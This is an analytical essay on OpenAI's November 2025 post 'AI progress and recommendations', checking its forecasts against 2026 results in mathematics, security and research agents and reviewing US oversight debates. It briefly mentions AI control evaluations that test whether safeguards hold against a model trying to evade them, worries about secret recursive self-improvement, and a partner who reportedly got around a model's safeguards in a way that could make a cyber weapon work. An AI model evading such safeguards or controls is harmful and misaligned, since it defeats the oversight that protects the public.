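# OpenAI's "AI progress and recommendations" (November 2025)

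## What OpenAI published and why it mattered

OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*, a policy post of about 1,200 words, on its website on 6 November 2025. The post is credited to OpenAI, with no individual authors named. Its central claim was that AI could already do far more than most people used it for. OpenAI also forecast when AI would start making discoveries and recommended what AI companies and governments should do about it.

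AI companies publish statements like this fairly often. This one is worth reading closely because OpenAI gave years for its forecasts, so anyone could check them later. It also called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic while asking for almost no new regulation of the AI already on sale.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI is pursuing RSI. According to Fortune (2026), some people hope that AI systems doing research would find better methods of alignment, but many safety experts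 fear that other abilities would improve faster than alignment, ending in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves humans behind.

### From the Turing test to catastrophe

OpenAI began with the Turing test, the 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether someone exchanging written messages with it can tell it from a person. The company wrote that the popular version of this milestone had gone "whooshing by" and daily life had carried on, though it cited no experiment. It focused on how little people had reacted, and expected much the same reaction to the next few years of progress.

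OpenAI wrote that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, while the best systems were outperforming the smartest humans in some very hard intellectual competitions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* took this as a reference to recent results at mathematics and coding olympiads. OpenAI admitted that the same systems were "spikey", brilliant in places and seriously weak in others, but judged them "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". This estimate is a hunch on a scale OpenAI did not define, and the last 20% of a researcher's job (deciding which question deserves a year's work, say) could easily be harder than the first 80%.

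OpenAI cited two trends in support. In software engineering, AI had gone within a few years from doing tasks that take a person seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour, and OpenAI expected it to do tasks that take days or weeks "soon". The cost of a given level of intelligence had also been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 63 cents a year later. The 40-fold figure is for a fixed level of ability, so it does not mean that the newest, best model gets cheaper. OpenAI showed no data or method for the figure.

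OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it said it could be wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted a similar forecast on X about a week earlier, in late October, but his was less confident and predicted larger discoveries. He wrote that systems "may" make small discoveries in 2026 and "could" make big ones in 2028.

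OpenAI had a recent reason to be careful about the size of the discoveries it forecast. In mid-October Kevin Weil, its vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and then deleted the announcement. The model had found existing answers on the internet, as Olson (2025) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. Nobody at OpenAI has linked the episode to the November wording, but it exposes a gap in the forecast, which gave no test for what counts as a discovery. In mathematics, at least, the gap hardly matters, because the results of 2026 went so far beyond "very small".

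OpenAI also predicted that day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia even when their tools improve. It expected benefits in health, materials science, drug development, climate modelling and personalised education. But it wrote that the economic transition might be very difficult and that "the fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change. These claims are consistent only if daily life stays stable for the next few years and the upheaval comes afterwards, and OpenAI did not say when the upheaval would begin.

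The tone changes in the paragraph on safety, where OpenAI said it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" but did not describe the catastrophe. It wrote that empirical safety research could inform global decisions, such as whether the whole field should slow down as recursive self-improvement gets closer. It also said that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it robustly, and that this would take more technical work.

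### The five recommendations

OpenAI's first recommendation was that frontier labs agree on safety principles and share safety research, news of emerging risks and ways to reduce "race dynamics", the pressure on each lab to move faster because its rivals are moving fast. The only specific standard it suggested was for AI control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to get around them. OpenAI cited building codes and fire standards as precedent.

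OpenAI described two schools of thought on public oversight. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" that society can absorb as it absorbed the printing press and the internet. Ordinary policy should then work, and AI at today's level should face minimal extra regulation and no "50-state patchwork", the industry's term for AI laws that differ between US states. OpenAI (2025) had already complained in an August letter to California's governor about some 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures. In the second view, superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much in that case, and proposed working closely with the executive branches and safety agencies of several countries.

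Under either view, the company wanted an "AI resilience ecosystem", meaning many overlapping defences against harm from AI. Its model was cybersecurity, where encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency teams together made the internet safe enough to rely on, rather than any single policy or company. It thought national governments could play a powerful role in encouraging the equivalent for AI through industrial policy.

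The recommendation on measurement is less ambitious. OpenAI asked frontier labs and governments to keep reporting on how AI affects the world, saying that prediction had gone poorly. It gave jobs as an example. Today's AI has different strengths and weaknesses from a human worker, so it is hard to tell from a system's abilities which jobs will change. A model that wins a mathematics contest may still fail at a routine task that an office depends on, so learning how AI changes office jobs requires observing how offices use it.

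The reasoning is hard to fault, but OpenAI proposed no specific measures, no timetable and nobody to check the labs' figures, although a company that reports on the harm done by its own product has an obvious interest in the result. In December 2025 WIRED reported, in a story excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's possible damage to the economy. Four people familiar with the matter said that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who left in September, two months before the post. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham's farewell message described a team caught between real research and acting as OpenAI's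 "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. WIRED's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily judge the charge, but it concerns the same kind of reporting that OpenAI was recommending to everyone.

In September 2026, OpenAI released early data on its own progress towards recursive self-improvement and called for rules requiring AI companies to disclose such progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This was a firmer demand than in November 2025, when OpenAI said only that reporting "could help". Such data cover how much AI speeds up research inside a lab, so they are of little use for judging its effect on jobs elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, took up part of the jobs question. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions a new Jobs and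 Economic Futures programme for understanding and shaping what work will mean to later generations.

OpenAI closed with what it called individual empowerment. It wanted adults to be free to use AI "on their own terms", within wide limits that society sets. It expected access to advanced AI to become a basic utility in the coming years, on a par with electricity, clean water or food, and argued that society should therefore support making the tools widely available.

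OpenAI had already argued in August 2025, in the Semafor opinion piece *To get AI right, it should be a right*, that everyone has a "Right to AI", and there too it compared AI with electricity. In April 2026, its global affairs team released policy proposals titled *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The accompanying list, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, again includes a "Right to AI", under which governments would treat access as essential. The team presented its proposals as a starting point for discussion, but the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a* (2026) gave equal space to critics who saw them as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

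Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* objected that OpenAI was asking governments to help pay for its own expansion, including by subsidising people's access to products like its own. The article is right about who would receive the subsidy, but it does not show that people who cannot afford AI would be better off without one. In April 2026 Altman set out five principles, the first of which promises AI access for everyone so that a few companies do not end up controlling superintelligence. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that Altman's alternative was access for users rather than a range of competing providers, which would let OpenAI stay at the centre. OpenAI's comparison of AI to a utility has the same weakness. A household with a reliable electricity supply has no say in running the power station,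 and OpenAI borrowed the idea of universal supply without mentioning the public regulators that, in many countries, set what suppliers may charge.

### Autumn 2025

Two weeks before OpenAI's post, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories, who soon numbered over 50,000 according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute also released a US poll. Hardin's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026),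 reported that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. (The institute's website now dates the announcement to March 2026.) OpenAI's post set a similar-sounding condition, but only for deploying superintelligence, so a lab could meet it and still develop superintelligence.

On 28 October OpenAI completed a long restructuring. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion and that the deal lifted old limits on raising capital. Taylor (2025), the board chair, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. He also used the cybersecurity comparison that reappeared nine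 days later in "AI progress and recommendations".

That same day Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced internal research goals in a livestream. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* listed them as a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them. The goals make the forecast for 2028 easier to understand, since OpenAI was predicting significant discoveries for the year in which it hoped to have a machine that could make them. They also explain why a post addressed to the general public mentions RSI.

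OpenAI published the post during a row over its finances. It had committed to roughly $1.4 trillion of computing capacity over the coming years, and on 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government "backstop" could lower the cost of financing such projects. Friar withdrew the word that night, writing that it had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. On 6 November, the day of the post, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not persuaded. In a letter to the White House on 18 November 2025, Warren cited a request that OpenAI had sent there on 27 October,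 and said the company had sought loan guarantees or grants for data centres and had asked for a tax credit meant for chip factories to be extended to them. OpenAI did not discuss its finances in the post, and the industrial policy it requested there was for defences against AI's harms.

Little of this background reached the press coverage, much of which came from Indian outlets and the technology trade press. Some stories led with the danger. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) called the post one of the company's starkest warnings yet, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* wrongly reported that OpenAI had called for independent audits and pre-deployment testing. Others led with 2028, including Capacity's *OpenAI predicts major AI breakthroughs by 2028, despite ‘serious weaknesses’* (2025) and a story by the Indian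 agency IANS, which ran in The Morung Express as *AI to make more ‘significant discoveries’ by 2028 and beyond, says OpenAI* and included none of the five recommendations. Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025) attributed the unsigned post to Altman, and the quotation in its headline does not appear in the post. None of these stories mentioned that OpenAI wanted minimal new regulation for the AI of the time, or that it doubted ordinary regulation could do much about superintelligence. Few safety commentators responded in detail.

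## Did the forecasts hold?

OpenAI did not define a "very small" discovery or a "more significant" one, so scoring the forecasts requires a test. A fair test is that a significant discovery must be new, verified by a person or system other than the AI, and considered important by specialists. A result that is new and correct but matters little to specialists counts as very small. By this test, AI reached the level forecast for 2028 during 2026 in mathematics and theoretical computer science, about two years earlier than OpenAI expected. The 2028 forecast is still open for laboratory science.

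### Mathematics and computer science

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, so it failed on nine in ten.

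One of the October results, in theoretical computer science, is a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is among the most heavily used calculations in computing. Since the 1960s, the standard method has needed about n log n steps for n data points. The new algorithm needs very slightly fewer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) did not expect anyone to deploy it soon and knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some of practical value.

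The result that best fits the test came in December. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is about when two spaces count as the same. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two coordinates fix a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the equivalent surface in five-dimensional space. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if their points can be matched one to one, continuously in both directions. A stricter standard also requires the match to be smooth in both directions, so that calculus carries over from one space to the other.

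GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to show the difference between a continuous match and a smooth one. The function matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero and so is not smooth there. That rules out only this one match, because sending every number to itself is a smooth match. To disprove the conjecture, somebody had to find a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously and show that no smooth match exists.

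An internal OpenAI model wrote six papers, dated 4 December 2026, that present disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison 2026) calls the conjecture the last great problem of geometric topology. Nobody can try every possible smooth match between a new space and the ordinary sphere, so the proofs use invariants, quantities that must be equal if two spaces match smoothly. Different values show that no smooth match exists. The lead paper takes its invariant from Khovanov homology, a tool for telling knots apart. A second proof counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations on the space, and the proof checker Lean verified that proof in full. The Lean theorem covers one exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary sphere topologically but not smoothly. One is enough to disprove the conjecture,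 but the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

Another result concerns prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that predicts roughly how many primes lie below any number x. Its error depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that they all lie on the strip's centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. One of OpenAI's October papers, 199 pages long and with a Lean proof, excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side, so the count of primes below x differs from the prediction by at most roughly x to the power 7/8. Leech and colleagues quoted the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined anyone proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

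The full proof came six weeks later from another company, which counts toward OpenAI's forecast because the forecast was about AI in general. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the announcement was four pages long and the formal Lean proof was 17 million lines. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. At the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them.

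Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asked what counts as an AI discovery when people have worked on the problem first. Awan's example was a proposed solution to another major problem, which OpenAI's agents reached in 88 hours, following earlier human research. The answer affects how much of a discovery belongs to the AI, but it doesn't make a theorem less new or important.

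A few famous results could be a lucky streak, so counting solutions from a fixed list of problems gives better evidence. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Mentions are only a rough guide to a problem's depth, and some of the solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, but neither point comes close to explaining a jump of that size.

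### Are the results "conceptually stale"?

Some sceptics on AI forums accept that the results are correct but are unimpressed. They call AI's mathematics "conceptually stale", meaning that the models use known methods to build counterexamples and other laborious constructions from known parts, and that mathematicians learn little from reading them.

The claim about counterexamples is wrong. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share for the October release, 78 out of 372 (21%).

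The claim about known parts is harder to dismiss, because even a general proof can be built from known parts. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The lead proof on exotic spheres follows a programme Morrison helped develop, and uses objects Morrison had defined with two colleagues.

But mathematicians also make discoveries by combining things they already have. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a space with an object borrowed from another field. Sauer found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". The model worked out where else to use Sauer's trick, which would give a human mathematician one good paper, probably two.

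OpenAI forecast that AI would make discoveries but did not mention new concepts. A lack of new concepts matters more for recursive self-improvement, where it is still unclear whether AI can find a better way of building AI or only refine the present one.

### Outside mathematics

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted several kinds of discoveries over time in its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* to check for a general speed-up in 2026. Mathematical discovery probably did speed up, though METR found this hard to measure and wrote the note before the autumn's results.

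The sharpest rise was in security flaws. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 to 36 by late June. AI companies or their tools were involved in finding 15 of those, 12 of them low severity. These are almost literally very small discoveries, since each is new and checkable and few matter much alone, but they add up. In November OpenAI reported that an automated system had found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, and had written patches for them.

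METR found no clear speed-up in optimisation, where people compete to make a known procedure faster or more efficient. It tracked seven records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. AI had contributed to two of them, but the pace of progress had not clearly changed on any. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", since AI companies keep announcing efficiency gains from their own tools. Perhaps the companies keep their best improvements secret, or perhaps people have spent far more on finding security flaws than on chess engines. Secrecy is the worrying explanation for anyone judging how close recursive self-improvement is, because better training methods are what an AI company would most want to hide.

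The forecast is hardest to score in laboratory science, where METR had no data series to plot. METR noted that biologists and chemists typically judge one another's work on its quality, and that where a field does have a single number to track, its problems are usually easy to check. OpenAI was still measuring basic skills in November 2026, when it published a set of 100 tasks that test how well agents interpret raw experimental data and handle everyday laboratory work.

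Verifying a discovery in biology usually takes slow experiments. An AI can test a thousand ideas for a proof overnight and have a computer check the one that works, while a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. This is a good reason to expect biology to lag behind mathematics even if the models are equally good at both.

### Longer tasks

OpenAI forecast that AI would "soon" do software tasks that take a person days or weeks. It measured task length by how long a person would need, so the 88 hours that its agents spent on one mathematical problem are not a measure of that task's length. OpenAI gave no date for "soon", but we can get some idea of progress from its reports on its own researchers.

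On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of work by human staff. eWeek pointed out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. People still chose what to work on, and Help Net Security noted that agents rarely did high-level planning.

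The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is more useful because it gives success rates. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

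OpenAI's report of an AI intern that does days of work is compatible with its report of agents that fail most half-day tasks, because the first is about what a system can do under direction and the second is about how often it succeeds alone. A 46% success rate is valuable to a researcher who can check the result quickly and try again, but much less so to one who has to redo the work to find out whether it is right. On this evidence, AI can do tasks that take days if they are well defined and supervised. The evidence that it can do tasks that take weeks is weaker.

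Task length may also be the wrong measure of AI ability. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it did not know how to think about systems that could do work that would take a person centuries. A year later, AI had helped to settle a question that mathematicians had worked on for 167 years, but OpenAI's agents still could not do most of an afternoon's work on the company's own software. The length of a task matters less than whether the model can check its progress.

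### The falling price of intelligence

OpenAI's estimate of a 40-fold fall describes "the last few years", so it is a forecast only if one assumes the trend will continue. The size of the fall also depends heavily on which ability the calculation holds fixed.

Eight months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), which tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, on a set of doctoral-level science questions, Epoch estimated a 40-fold fall a year. OpenAI may have taken its 40-fold figure from there, though it named no source. The figure is a plausible middle value, but quoting it alone hides how wide the range is. Epoch also warned that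 the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

AI bills have not fallen along with the price of intelligence. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen put the heaviest use at up to $23,000. People buy more when the price falls, and they move to newer models, which the 40-fold figure does not cover.

Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each of the October mathematics results used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. The model solved about one problem in eleven, so if the failed attempts cost about the same, each solved problem cost closer to $1,000 to $11,000. That is still less than a university pays a mathematician for a few months of work.

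### Daily life

OpenAI expected daily life to stay "surprisingly constant", as it had after AI passed the Turing test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this prediction absurd because OpenAI's central goal is to build superintelligence, which the same post discussed.

Mowshowitz is right about the long run. The chatbots that passed the Turing test answered questions but left people to do most of the work, so we would expect people's habits to stay much the same. A superintelligence could do the work itself, so the passing of the Turing test is a poor guide to what would happen then. Even if OpenAI's prediction covered only the next few years, that period includes March 2028, its own target for a fully autonomous AI researcher.

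Some evidence from computer security in 2026 supports OpenAI's forecast. AI's progress in this field could have affected ordinary people quickly, since criminals can exploit flaws just as developers can fix them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of the year. The number of disclosed flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, but the number of flaws known to have been used by attackers grew by only 10%. This may change, because attacks can come months or years after disclosure.

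The prediction seems to hold less well for people who work close to the technology. At OpenAI, agents now do some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, and Help Net Security reported that staff were asking human support for help less often.

Mathematicians have seen a bigger change. METR counted 377 new papers in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) in January 2026 and 743 in July. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, wrote two days after the October release that mathematics as a research discipline would have to undergo "a massive transformation".

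## Public oversight and AI resilience

At least in mathematics, AI progress has been about two years ahead of OpenAI's forecast. The company's advice on public oversight depends on how fast AI advances, so it is more urgent than it seemed in November 2025.

### Two views, no new law

OpenAI described two views of AI and applied the first, "normal technology", to AI "at around today's capability levels", so it wanted little new regulation of such AI and no patchwork of state laws. It still wanted governments to promote innovation, protect the privacy of people's conversations with AI and work with companies against misuse.

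If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, OpenAI recommended most of the same measures, but reasoned that if society cannot adapt in the normal way, typical regulation will not do much either. Companies would therefore have to work closely with executive branches and agencies in several countries, such as the AI safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

There is a decent case for this, partly because legislatures are slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law for frontier labs, until September 2025. If AI systems started improving themselves over a few months, a bill could be out of date before the vote. Agencies can act in days. They also have resources that companies lack. OpenAI's later policy paper *Democratic Governance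 of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers for testing models. OpenAI also wrote that accountability to public institutions should come first, even if the way to get there differs from the past.

Zvi Mowshowitz noted on 13 November 2025 that both views lead to no new law, because regulation would burden AI if it is normal and would not work if it isn't. Mowshowitz argued that this leaves the President to make decisions about superintelligence without a legal framework, and that OpenAI had offered no actual recommendation. That last criticism is a little harsh, since coordinating safety institutes against bioterrorism is a recommendation of sorts, but OpenAI did not say what the agencies should be able to order, when they could order it, or who could overrule them.

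OpenAI's argument is weak where it moves from "typical regulation will not do much" to relying on the executive. If ordinary rules are too weak for superintelligence, one could also conclude that it needs stronger ones. Agencies also get most of their powers from laws. A fire brigade can break down a door without waiting for a vote because a legislature gave it that power in advance. The slowness of legislatures is a good reason to write detailed rules and settle who may do what before an emergency starts.

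OpenAI also didn't say at what capability level minimal regulation should end. "Today's" referred to the AI of November 2025, and a year later AI was proving famous conjectures. Without a stated threshold, each company can decide for itself when AI has stopped being a normal technology.

### What the "normal technology" authors recommend

The phrase "normal technology" comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero, and they partly agree with OpenAI about light regulation. They oppose licences for powerful models and warn that early rules can write bad categories into law. For example, a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would treat software that reads scanned forms the same as software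 that decides claims.

But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no need to choose between regulating AI and spreading it, because regulation can help technology spread. A 2000 US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online commerce, and small drones spread rapidly after the aviation regulator set clear rules for them in 2016. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also cautiously support having several competing regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about patchworks of regulation.

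They also reason differently about uncertainty. OpenAI matched a policy to each view of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on which view is right, and they distrust numerical estimates of the risk of catastrophe because there are no similar past events to base them on. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

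On 12 November 2025, six days after OpenAI's post, the two published a joint article in *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. The article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points on which all five agree. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. They define strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper.

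So far this resembles OpenAI's two schools, but the group also recommended policies for the present. It said governments should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and should have their own experts to follow the industry. Independent auditors should evaluate models during training and at its end. The group also agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, so the public must quickly get information about capabilities, safeguards and safety incidents.

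These were only a handful of people, and they were not responding to OpenAI. They also misjudged the pace, since both camps expected that AI in early 2029 could not yet discover new science independently. Still, if people who disagree this deeply about superintelligence all want compulsory transparency, Congress can require it without first settling the disagreement. Recursive self-improvement could serve as the threshold that OpenAI left out, since Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the text that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it.

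### Governing by letter

The US government began to act through the executive branch in 2026. In May the White House called off the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, reported that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had phoned President Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry worries that a "voluntary" review would become a licensing system.

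Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. The order instructs the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, saw the voluntary design as the main flaw because developers can decline to take part.

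Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

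The legal route was probably a letter that immediately requires a single company to get an export licence, without the usual public consultation. It is less clear whether this was lawful, because a user abroad who types a question to a model never receives the model itself, and Rozenshtein doubted that remote use counts as an export. A Harvard Law Review blog essay added that Commerce could hardly have relied on its list of controlled items instead, because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a model) on that list.

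Sacks and Anthropic also disputed the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government restored access on 1 July, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026).

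On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news" on X. The government cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That article, also by Conner, called the framework voluntary "in name only". The Center is left-leaning, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October.

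The label "de facto licensing" fits because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight will treat a request from Washington almost as an order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after release.

These events are the closest thing so far to a test of OpenAI's advice to rely on the executive branch. It acted quickly, but it was not accountable in any way the public could check, since it published no standard for Anthropic to meet and no procedure for an appeal. Conner pointed out that under secret rules an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Mowshowitz's worry about decisions without a legal framework proved largely correct, though the government relied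 on an existing export law, which at least gave Anthropic something to dispute. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should set standards and a defined process.

### OpenAI asks for a law

By then OpenAI had come to support legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on the same day as Trump's order, proposes that Congress turn the laws of California, New York and Illinois into a national law. Frontier labs would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, protect their model weights and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism" because the states write the rules first and Congress adopts them. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on the same frontier risks.

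The other main proposal would require the most capable models to go through tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models, before public release. This requirement would begin once CAISI has the staff and money. But OpenAI wanted CAISI only to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings with its response and then decide for itself how to proceed. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

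Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026), wrote that the blueprint "exceeds expectations a lot", but worried about enforcement. He thought million-dollar fines were too small to matter to companies of this size, and that the federal government, once it had taken over from the states, might enforce the law selectively or not at all. He also worried that Congress might adopt a weaker version of the state rules, override the states and never return to the subject.

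Mowshowitz also raised the harder problem of what happens when a test result comes back "flashing red". The national security agencies would step in whether or not a law told them to. If the law omits the power to block, officials still exercise it through whatever other powers they can find, as they did with Anthropic ten days after OpenAI published the proposal.

OpenAI's view of the states changed even more. In July, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, praised California, New York and Illinois for moving the country towards a common baseline, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). In September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he asked Congress for mandatory national regulation, along with shared standards on when to slow or stop development. Until Congress acted, he wanted the states to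 "fill the vacuum", and he endorsed four more California bills covering independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for children and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

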